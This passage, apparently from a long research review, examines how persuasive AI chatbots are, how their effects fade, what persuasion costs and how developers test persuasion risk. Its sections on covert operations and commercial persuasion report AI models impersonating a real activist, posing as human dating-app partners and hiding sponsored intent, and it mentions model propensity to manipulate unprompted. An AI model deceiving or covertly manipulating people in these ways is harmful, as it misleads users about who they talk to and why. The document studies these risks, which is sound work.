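That total is only an illustration. If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, the sampling error on the difference between two of them would be about 0.04 standard deviations before any statistical adjustment, which is larger than the estimated effect. The true effect could be zero, or two or three times the estimate. The result also comes from one policy, which may not have come up often. Someone like Johnson, who asks a chatbot to compare candidates, has raised the subject and wants an answer, so an average over eight weeks of ordinary use may be a poor guide to how much a biased reply could influence such a user.

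Campaigns can't use this route the way they use texting, because they don't control the chatbot, and the companies that do have reasons to hold back. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. When Johnson brought up politics, ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't try to manipulate Johnson's views or say how to vote. A company caught favoring one side could lose users to a competitor. Governments that control the development of AI may worry less about this. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, who are otherwise skeptical, expect some of AI's largest political effects to come from states building their preferred narratives into the technology, according to *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*.

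People who don't run a chatbot can still try to influence its answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) predicts that people will increasingly write online material to get it included in AI answers, as they have long done for search engines. A campaign could publish detailed pages about a local race that newspapers barely cover, and a chatbot might draw on them when a voter asks about the candidates. The campaign would pay for the writing instead of the voter's attention. But it couldn't control whether the chatbot used its pages or how the chatbot answered the voter's next question.

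## How much of the effect survives time, repetition and the step to action?

The effect of a persuasive conversation can fade with time, and a second or third conversation with the same person may add less than the first. People may also change their opinion without acting on it. How much each problem matters depends on what the persuader wants. A charity that collects a donation on the spot loses nothing if the donor's enthusiasm fades the next day, but an election campaign that wins someone over in June needs that person to still agree and to vote in November.

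### Fading after one conversation

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners from their experiments with human and AI persuaders to answer the same questions again. More than two-thirds of those who had discussed a political issue responded (2,782 people).

| Persuader | Effect immediately (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | 95 percent confidence interval for the later effect |
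|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's effect fell to about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. These results don't establish that AI's effects last longer in proportion to their size, because the human persuaders' confidence interval is wide enough that they could have kept a quarter of their effect.

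Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect faded faster than a person's, though they had a reason to expect it. AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little chance to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend not to last as long. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up (published a plan for it in advance), but they used the same statistical models as in the original experiments. People came back at similar rates whether they had talked with AI or a person.

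The follow-up also bears on the common doubt that participants in survey experiments may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain this way. This is a good reason to trust the 1.9 points that remained, but a weaker one for trusting the 11 points that disappeared, some of which could have been politeness.

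Much of the loss seems to happen within weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy. Their warmth toward Republicans rose by 9.75 points compared with Democrats who chatted about cats and dogs, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. A week later, the difference was about 0.15 standard deviations. In the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbots kept 58 percent of their effect on attitudes to college funding after five weeks.

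If the persuasive effect kept fading at the rate in the *Levers* study, almost none of it would be left by the time of the 2026 follow-up. At that rate, 40 percent survives each month, which leaves 1 percent after five months and about 0.01 percent after ten. In the 2026 experiments, about 14 percent remained. They used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

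Some changes in belief may last longer. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, report that belief fell by 22 percent and describe the reduction as durable. The follow-up was two months after the conversation. According to Rani and colleagues, the chatbot worked by answering each person's own reasons with factual evidence, and the effect disappeared when it argued without such evidence. Someone who learns that a supposed fact is false may have little reason to believe it again, whereas someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing arguments from both sides. That could explain the difference, but the experiments didn't test it.

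Smaller studies have found both lasting and short-lived effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in people's moral judgments were still present about two weeks after a conversation, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested AI conversations that went against what people expected of the two parties, and most of the effects did not persist. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about free trade and a legal market in kidneys, and most of the attitude changes lasted at least a week.

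The effects of static messages fade too. The video that Chen and colleagues tested lost about as much of its effect as their chatbots did, although in the vaccination trial the effect of the official text lasted longer than that of the chatbots. So fading is a reason to expect less from persuasion in general, but it doesn't make dialogue a worse choice than an advertisement.

### What fading does to the cost

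If an effect halves, the cost per persuaded person doubles. The next table uses the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid for a conversation with someone recruited through an unpaid Meta advertisement. It starts from the 12.9-point effect in the 2026 experiments and applies the one-month persistence from the *Levers* study.

| Time since the conversation | Effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
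| None | 12.9 points | $29 |
| One month | 4.6 to 5.4 points | $68 to $79 |
| 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points | $194 |

These figures assume that people who respond to an advertisement are as persuadable as paid survey participants, but they may be less so. They also count 100 points of movement as one persuaded person, although ratings can move without anyone changing sides. The one-month figures are close to the $74 that Chen and colleagues calculated from their own five-week result, even though the two calculations use different experiments. The last row is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which puts the cost anywhere between $112 and $920.

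Human persuaders would cost more per persuaded person even if they worked for free. Recruiting a listener through the same advertisement costs $3.63, which comes to about $50 per persuaded person with the 7.3-point effect measured immediately after the conversation, and more than $900 with an effect of 0.4 points. The true effect may be zero, in which case no one remains persuaded.

A campaign can avoid most of this increase by holding its conversations in the last week before an election. The effect then has little time to fade, so the cost on election day would be much closer to $29 than to $194. But a campaign that waits has less time to find willing listeners, and it has to buy their attention when advertising prices are highest. Waiting also doesn't help someone trying to change opinion for good, such as a group seeking wider acceptance of a policy.

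### Repeating the conversation

Repeated contact could renew an effect that fades, and AI makes repetition cheap. Suppose conversations take place a month apart, each adds E points, and a share r of the total effect survives from one month to the next. Immediately after the nth conversation, the effect is

E(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

With monthly conversations, an initial effect of 12.9 points and 40 percent surviving each month, the total approaches 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 just before the next. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first. The table compares that assumption with one in which each conversation adds half as much as the one before.

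| Conversation | Total effect if every conversation adds 12.9 points | Total effect if each adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Second | 18.1 points | 11.6 points |
| Third | 20.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Fourth | 20.9 points | 4.8 points |

In the last column, the listener drifts back toward their original view despite talking to the AI every month. Researchers don't know which column is closer to the truth, so they don't know whether cheap repetition makes persuasion last. Many people in the 2026 experiments had several conversations, but within each study they discussed a different issue every time. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

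A second conversation on the same issue may add less than the first. The average conversation in the 2026 experiments already contained about 37 checkable claims, so a second would have to repeat them or use weaker ones. But people forget most of what they read, so repeating the best arguments might restore some of the lost effect.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of repeated AI conversations about a single topic, but it cannot settle this question. Its dataset covers 770 Italian adults who each talked with the same model once a week for four weeks. Each participant discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation, and kept the same topic throughout. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

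Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analyzed these ratings. People who began with strong convictions mostly kept them, and a typical rating moved by only about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Those who trusted language models more tended to report a greater change of opinion, but people often misjudge how much something has influenced them. The study also had no control group, so it can't show what the conversations caused. The models had no position to argue for. They were told to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. A model instructed to win people over to a policy might have had more effect.

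Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. A chatbot argued with them when they were wrong. Their accuracy improved by an average of 21 percent while they had its help, so people kept accepting its arguments over several sessions. However, the study tested repeated persuasion on different questions, because each session used new items. The conversations corrected particular beliefs but did not make people better at spotting false ones. When participants judged unfamiliar items without the chatbot, they were 15.3 percent less accurate in the fourth week than at the start.

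Results from within single conversations also suggest diminishing returns. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their stance less often as a conversation went on, and rarely after about 20 turns. This is only indirect evidence about repeated conversations, because a month's break might make people more open again. Kalla's eight-week study of covert persuasion comes closer to ordinary use, but the persuasion moved attitudes by only about 1 percentage point.

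Repeated persuasion also requires people to come back. Carrillo and colleagues report that of the 2,644 survey panel members who registered for the Talk2AI study, 814 (31 percent) completed all four conversations. If voters who answered a campaign's texts returned at that rate, the Wisconsin campaign, which sent 55 texts per conversation, would have to send nearly 180 for each person who completed four. The number may be even higher, because those voters had not signed up for a study and many had asked only one question.

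Still, a second conversation with the same person is cheap. Suppose a campaign texts its previous listeners at 7 cents each and half of them reply. Invitations then cost 14 cents per conversation, and computing for six turns adds 12 cents at the higher prices used earlier, for a total of 26 cents. At that price, a second conversation only needs to add 0.9 points to match the $29 cost of persuading someone new. If one in ten replied, it would need to add 2.9 points. A second conversation could therefore be worth paying for even if it had less than a quarter of the first one's effect.

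The saving would be much smaller with a human persuader, who would have to be paid again. The low cost of computing matters most for later conversations because computing is nearly half of their 26-cent price but only a small part of the price of a first conversation. A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't need to invite them back, but it can't count on them to discuss the same political issue every month.

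### People who already agree

Repetition is also limited because nobody can be persuaded of what they already believe. If half of a group supports a policy and each conversation wins over a fifth of those who don't yet, the first conversation raises support by 10 percentage points, the second by 8 and the third by 6.4. The gains shrink even though the AI argues equally well each time. Ratings on a 100-point scale have a similar limit, because someone who starts at 90 can't rise more than 10 points.

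In experiments, AI dialogue had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, but 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. With the most persuasive combination of model and methods, they estimated effects of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who disagreed. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may be partly because people who already agreed had little room to move.

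A campaign that invites everyone may get disappointing results if its own supporters are the most willing to talk. If there are as many supporters as opponents, and supporters accept an invitation twice as often, two-thirds of the conversations will be with people who already agree. Repeated conversations could make the mix worse, since someone who disliked the first one is less likely to return. A campaign with good data on voters' views can invite only opponents, but it will probably pay more for each conversation.

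This limit partly lifts with time, because people whose new opinions fade can be persuaded again. A campaign that talks to the same voters every few months may therefore change their opinions more with each conversation than one that returns the next day, but it would mostly be paying to restore opinions that had faded. Conversations with supporters may still be useful, because many people who agree with a cause have never done anything for it.

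### From opinion to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which frontier models asked people to act. The researchers recruited 8,000 UK adults in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Each person either talked with AI about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and pig welfare, or had a neutral conversation on another topic. Conversations averaged about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to hear from the organization behind the petition.

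| Outcome | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Gave money the study had set aside for charity to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 pp | – |

AI increased donations from people's own bonuses by about 8 pence per person, or 12 pence when the bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and AI added an average of 2.3 clicks. The increase in clicks was no longer statistically significant without a petition about child poverty. AI had the largest effect on signing a petition, which took little effort and no money.

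On the same assumption about recruited listeners, and at $3.68 per conversation, each additional signature costs about $19 if the effect is 19.7 percentage points and about $29 if it is 12.8 points. Unlike a change of opinion, which can fade, a signature still counts if the signer later loses interest.

The researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

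These correlations are across conditions, so they don't show that individuals act independently of their opinions. They are also too imprecise to rule out a real relationship. The 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18 across eight. The strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

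Other results in the same experiments give better reasons to separate opinion from action. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. A model that could choose among all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. Conversations in which people said they had learned more changed attitudes more, but they didn't produce more signatures.

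AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it produced signatures mainly among those who did. Much of the effect on behavior was therefore mobilization, which means getting people to act on views they already hold. A study that measured only opinions would miss this effect, because a supporter who signs may give the same answer about the issue before and after the conversation.

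It would therefore be wrong to estimate the effect on action by subtracting the people who don't follow through from the effect on opinion. A 12.9-point effect on opinion could produce almost no votes if the people persuaded never vote, and a conversation that changed nobody's mind could still produce many signatures.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasion led people to act and whether the effect lasted. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what donations to Save the Children achieve and compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude raised donations by 21.3 percent of participants' £1 bonus (95 percent confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent (1.5 to 11.6).

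AI did better than the canvassers partly because the share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher, and partly because the average gift among donors was larger by 12.9 percent of the bonus. In its earlier work for the charity, the canvassing firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The stakes in the experiment were low, so it can't show whether AI would have the same advantage if it asked for £36 of someone's own money.

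About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and again asked how much of it they wanted to donate. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 percent of the bonus (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 percent immediately after the conversations. Even the top of that interval is about a third of the original lead.

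The charity would still have kept the first donation. The participants had no second conversation before the second decision, so the result shows that the effect of one conversation faded but doesn't show whether another would have worked. A fundraiser could also ask for a monthly payment while the effect was strongest, which would continue until the donor canceled. Hackenburg and colleagues list recurring donations and the choice of candidate in an election among the outcomes that still need testing. A campaign can't collect a vote during a conversation in June, but where people can vote early or by mail, it could time the conversation for when they have a ballot in hand.

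## What happens when many parties can afford it?

A campaign that can buy AI conversations usually has an opponent who can buy them too. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has suggested that if both sides deploy equally good chatbots, we may "persuade ourselves to a draw." Thousands of people would change their minds in each direction without changing the result. Andrew Guess, another political scientist, has replied that the two sides may have unequal access to the technology and unequal audiences.

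Suppose two campaigns compete for N undecided voters. The first holds conversations with a share a₁ of them and has a persuasion effect of E₁, and the second has a₂ and E₂. The first campaign's net gain is

N(a₁E₁ − a₂E₂).

If there are 1 million undecided voters and a conversation shifts support by 5 percentage points toward whichever campaign holds it, a campaign that talks with 2 percent of them gains 1,000 votes. An opponent that talks with 1 percent gains 500, leaving the first campaign 500 votes ahead. At $4 a conversation, the first campaign spends $80,000 and its opponent $40,000. If the opponent then matches that spending and finds as many listeners, the lead disappears, and the two campaigns have spent a total of $160,000 with no net gain for either.

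A net gain of 500 votes moves the margin by 500, or by 1,000 if all of those voters switched sides. Neither shift would have changed the 2020 result in Arizona. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, so a shift of 1,000 would have changed that result, but 500 would not have. Local races often have margins in the hundreds, but they also have far fewer undecided voters.

A better model can win a campaign as many extra votes as a larger audience can. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive model had nearly 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive one. If two opposing campaigns each held 20,000 conversations, one with an effect of 5 percentage points and the other with 7.9, the gap would be about 580 votes. But both models were on sale to the public, so a campaign using the weaker one could switch. A campaign has more trouble catching up with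 an opponent that has more phone numbers, or whose target voters are more willing to answer.

Even an exact tie in votes can favor the side with the weaker case. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). A campaign with poor evidence could therefore match one with good evidence by making as many claims, and the campaign with good evidence would lose an advantage it might have had in a slower debate. The argument also holds only if someone is making the opposing case to the same audience. A shop recommending a product usually has no such opponent.

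### Rulers who prefer a divided public

Coppock's argument assumes that each side wants as many supporters as it can get. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) modeled rulers who can choose how many people agree with them and showed that such rulers may prefer an evenly split public.

The model starts with a single ruling elite. In each period, depending on circumstances, the elite wants policy 1 with probability π and policy 0 otherwise. It gains H if it gets the policy it wants, but that requires the support of at least half the public. If a share p of the public supports policy 1, the elite can change the share to p′ at a cost of c(p′ − p). The cost is the same in both directions and rises faster than the size of the change, so winning over a second tenth of the public costs more than winning over the first. Audience saturation would produce this kind of cost curve.

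For numerical solutions, Kunievsky uses the cost k(p′ − p)², where a smaller k means cheaper persuasion. In the last period, the elite will pay for a shift only if it costs less than H, so the largest shift worth considering is

Δ = √(H/k).

Suppose H is 1, 70 percent of the public supports policy 1, and the elite now wants policy 0. It has to lower support by 20 percentage points. If k is 10, that costs 0.4, and the elite is better off by 0.6. If k is 100, it costs 4, so the elite doesn't try.

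In earlier periods, the elite also has to prepare for the possibility that it will want a different policy later. When opinion is evenly split, it can get either policy at almost no cost, so it has a reason to move opinion toward 50 percent even when most people already agree with it. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion toward one at least as fast when persuasion is cheaper. "Polarization" here means only that the public is evenly divided on one question, not that the two halves hold extreme views or dislike each other.

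Competition changes the incentive. In the second version of the model, two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An even split is now a liability for the elite in power, because its successor can tip opinion the other way for almost nothing. It may prefer a majority so large that overturning it would cost the successor more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock." When the game lasts two periods, the majority has to exceed one half by Δ. With H equal to 1, that gives:

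| Cost of persuasion (k) | Largest shift worth paying for | Majority that is safe from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points | 60% |
| 25 | 20 percentage points | 70% |
| 6.25 | 40 percentage points | 90% |
| 4 | 50 percentage points | 100% |

As persuasion gets cheaper, an elite needs a larger majority to lock in its policy. Once k falls below 4, no majority is safe. Kunievsky's numerical solutions for a long series of turns show a similar pattern, in which high costs can preserve large majorities and low costs bring the public to an even split. In the two-period game, an elite that starts from an even split never builds a safe majority, because doing so would cost it H and it could expect to gain less than H in the next period. Building one is worth the cost only when opinion already leans far enough in one direction.

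These results depend on opinion staying where the elite moves it. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up months later, most of AI's effect had disappeared. If persuasion fades that quickly, an elite has less reason to pay for a convenient division of opinion, or a safe majority, before it needs one. The single elite's preference for an even split also depends on its being unsure what it will want later. If π is close to 1, the elite has little need to prepare for a change of policy.

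In the two-elite model, an elite can persuade only while it is in power, whereas Coppock's draw requires both sides to speak at once. The model therefore fits a government that dominates the media better than it fits two parties in an American election. It also lets the elite move the whole public by 10 or 20 percentage points, but in the example of 1 million undecided voters, 20,000 conversations moved overall support by 0.1 points. Kunievsky doesn't estimate how far AI has lowered k, and if attention makes up most of the cost, even free computing may not lower it much.

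### Small organizations and volunteer movements

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two opposite ways that persuasive AI could redistribute influence. The richest corporations, campaigns and governments could get the best systems and use them in place of professional persuaders. Or cheap, widely available systems could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

Lower labor costs don't by themselves favor small organizations. If the price of a conversation falls by half for everyone, an organization with ten times the budget can still buy ten times as many conversations. The organizations that gain most are those that had an audience but no staff to talk to it. A charity with three employees and 50,000 e-mail subscribers could never have talked with each subscriber individually, but a chatbot could talk with all those who wanted to. A charity that has to pay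 people to listen gains much less. In the Save the Children experiment, the listeners' time cost far more than the extra donations brought in.

Movements with many volunteers could lose some of their advantage. The French door-to-door campaign had tens of thousands of volunteers, which a richer rival couldn't easily buy. A rival with money but few enthusiasts can now use AI to hold large numbers of conversations. But volunteers still have better access to voters. Canvassers in the six American cities talked with a far larger share of the people on their lists than the AI texting campaign in Wisconsin did.

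### Covert operations

Covert propagandists have to pay their employees, any of whom might expose the operation. Goldstein and colleagues give two Russian examples from before language models were good enough to help. At a news site run by Russian military intelligence, articles credited to invented journalists began to include text plagiarized from each other, and an editor elsewhere noticed and investigated. Another operation hired real freelance journalists without telling them who they were working for, and some of them looked into the publication and found out. A language model can write original articles in seconds, so an operator has less need to copy or to hire outsiders.

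Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that cheaper text would bring in more propagandists and favor firms that sell influence to clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) documents both. It covers nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models, whose operators included government officials, state media staff, private firms, local political operators and an exiled opposition movement. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. One person in Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 longer stories. Operators linked to Iranian state institutions used Claude for planning and administrative work that Anthropic says would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

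Most of this material had few real readers. State media, which already had radio and television channels, reached the widest audiences. That fits the argument that attention is the scarce resource, but Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and it can't see operations that use only other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which covers several covert operations on its systems, likewise found that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

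Nearly all the political material Anthropic describes consisted of static messages. But in one case, operators Anthropic linked to an Iranian exile group had Claude imitate a real activist and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Such an impostor avoids much of the recruitment problem, because people who ignore a campaign's texts will often answer someone they know. Anthropic doesn't report whether the conversations changed anyone's views.

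Fraud provides the clearest evidence that covert dialogue can run on a large scale. In two weeks of April 2026, a China-based company used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk with at least 25,000 people on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. A person writing one message a minute could send 4,800 in two 40-hour weeks, so the company would have needed nearly 500 full-time writers to match that. It still hired real people for tasks the AI couldn't do, such as live video calls. The company had no trouble getting people to talk because they had come to the apps looking for conversation, which a political propagandist can't usually count on.

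When an operator replaces employees with a commercial model, the model's supplier may monitor how it is used. Anthropic often saw influence operations while their operators were still preparing them, and it banned the accounts it found. But single conversations can look harmless. The dating company's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Anthropic has also seen banned or blocked users move to open-source models, which they can run without a supplier's permission, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

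### Sellers and the companies that own the chatbots

Shoppers come to a chatbot for advice, so a seller doesn't have to persuade them to start talking. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* shows how much influence that gives whoever controls the advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalog, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked with one of five leading models, whose instructions varied.

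| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

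Putting the search results into a chat made little difference, but active persuasion raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. The labels and warning had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion. Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot harder to detect but reduced its effect by about 20 percentage points, so a seller that wants to avoid detection has to give up some sales.

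Participants could then exchange their book for $1. Between 61 and 70 percent did so in each condition, with no significant difference between conditions, so the persuaded participants seemed to value their books about as much as everyone else did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page, a change that could be due to chance. Most of those who had kept a book they were persuaded to choose still kept it after learning this, but little was at stake in choosing a free e-book.

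If rival sellers can all pay for a chatbot's recommendation, much of the benefit may go to the company that owns the chatbot. Suppose a publisher earns $3 a copy and persuasion adds 34 sales per 100 conversations. The publisher could pay up to about $1 per conversation without losing money, and competing bids would push the price toward that limit. The chatbot's owner would spend 5 to 12 cents of that on computing and keep the rest. Persuasion would probably add fewer sales if buyers were spending their own money, since the study participants didn't have to pay for their books.

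Politics has a similar asymmetry. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access to the best models, the companies that build them can favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. If a model has an effect of 5 percentage points for one side and 4 for the other, and each side holds 20,000 conversations, the favored side gains a net 200 votes. That is a small number in one race, but the same bias would apply in every contest where both sides used the model. The disadvantaged campaign could switch to another supplier or run an open-weight model itself, perhaps with some loss of quality. The same control over models also lets a company cut off a covert propagandist.

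### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can help people whom other methods haven't reached. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why talking with AI makes people less likely to believe conspiracy theories. As in earlier research, a chatbot that had to argue without evidence did much worse than the standard version. The other changes made no detectable difference. When participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The AI therefore didn't need to hide that it was trying to persuade them, though the comparison with the standard version can't rule out that the warning weakened the effect by as much as 6 points.

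A version told to be brief wrote about half as many words as the standard one and made a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2). It still reduced belief by 13.8 points. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but a believer in a conspiracy theory may need good answers to a few specific points more than a lot of information. Someone correcting a false belief may therefore be able to use shorter conversations, which leave more time to check each claim.

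Arguing with evidence doesn't necessarily lead people to the truth, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and listeners in their own experiments were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether AI dialogue leaves people better informed depends heavily on who builds the model and what they tell it to do.

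### What a conversation replaces

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. In the vaccination trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot did much better than nothing but no better than the official health text. It was useful for parents who would otherwise have read nothing, but a health service that replaced the text with it would have gained nothing and might have lost a little.

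The same reasoning applies to political persuasion. Going by the experiment with professional canvassers, a campaign that replaces a canvasser with a chatbot gains 5.9 points per conversation. If the voter would otherwise have heard from nobody, the chatbot adds its full effect of 12.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much existing political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so a chatbot that makes some errors could still be better than what it replaces. It could also replace something better, such as careful reporting or a talk with a well-informed friend.

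This comparison can show how much a chatbot changes people's opinions, but someone still has to decide whether the change is for the better. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose using deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, ordinary people receive balanced information, discuss an issue with each other and then give their opinions again. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, its influence looks more like help in thinking the issue through. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and compared the changes in opinion with those from four earlier deliberative polls. The standard suits a chatbot that people consult for advice better than one that a campaign has told to argue for a position, because the campaign's chatbot would argue the same side even if deliberation had moved people the other way.

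## How should persuasion risk be assessed when conversation is cheap?

Developers often test how persuasive a model is before they release it, but most tests cover only the immediate change in people's views, and some don't measure even that. These tests leave out the cost of getting someone's attention, how long the change lasts, and what the person would otherwise have heard.

### What common tests measure

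The simplest way to test persuasion is to have people rate how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues write that OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it classed o1, a model from 2024, as a medium persuasion risk. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which ratings rarely matched how much a message changed people's attitudes. A developer that relies on ratings could miss a model that changes minds with plain, unimpressive messages, or worry about one that only sounds convincing.

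Anthropic directly measured how people's views changed in a 2024 study. Participants said how strongly they supported a claim, such as that college athletes shouldn't receive salaries, then read an argument by a person or a model and answered again. Chen and colleagues consider this a better measure, but they point out that Anthropic didn't compare human and AI arguments within each claim, which may have biased the result. Participants who read a single argument also can't object to it, so the test wouldn't measure any advantage a model gains by answering objections.

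In experiments with AI dialogue, participants can raise objections and the AI can answer them. But researchers pay people to take part, so the results measure whether people accept the AI's arguments, not how many would encounter them outside the study.

In a Google DeepMind study of manipulation (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to explicit steering by a model, non-explicit steering, or a comparison condition without AI. They measured attitudes beforehand and both attitudes and behavior afterward. They distinguish efficacy, how well a model's manipulation works, from propensity, how often the model attempts it. Propensity matters most for general-purpose chatbots, which might manipulate users without being told to. Neither measure includes the cost of finding a listener.

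### A benchmark against campaign advertisements

For their 2026 benchmark of frontier models, Chen and colleagues ran two dialogue experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The August 2025 experiment compared chatbots with campaign advertisements on college tuition and the minimum wage. In November, the researchers tested newer models on the same two issues and had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. The median November conversation had seven turns, with 68 words from the participant and 757 from the chatbot.

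Half of the chatbots, chosen at random, were instructed simply to persuade. The others were instructed to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The table gives the November results.

| Model | Average effect | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
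| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models under one set of instructions and the smallest under the other. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2.3 to 5.4 percentage points, but the August experiment had a similar result, with GPT-4.1 moving people 17.1 points under the plain instructions and 12.7 under the informational ones. A developer that tries a single set of instructions could badly underestimate how persuasive a model is, and should treat the result as a minimum.

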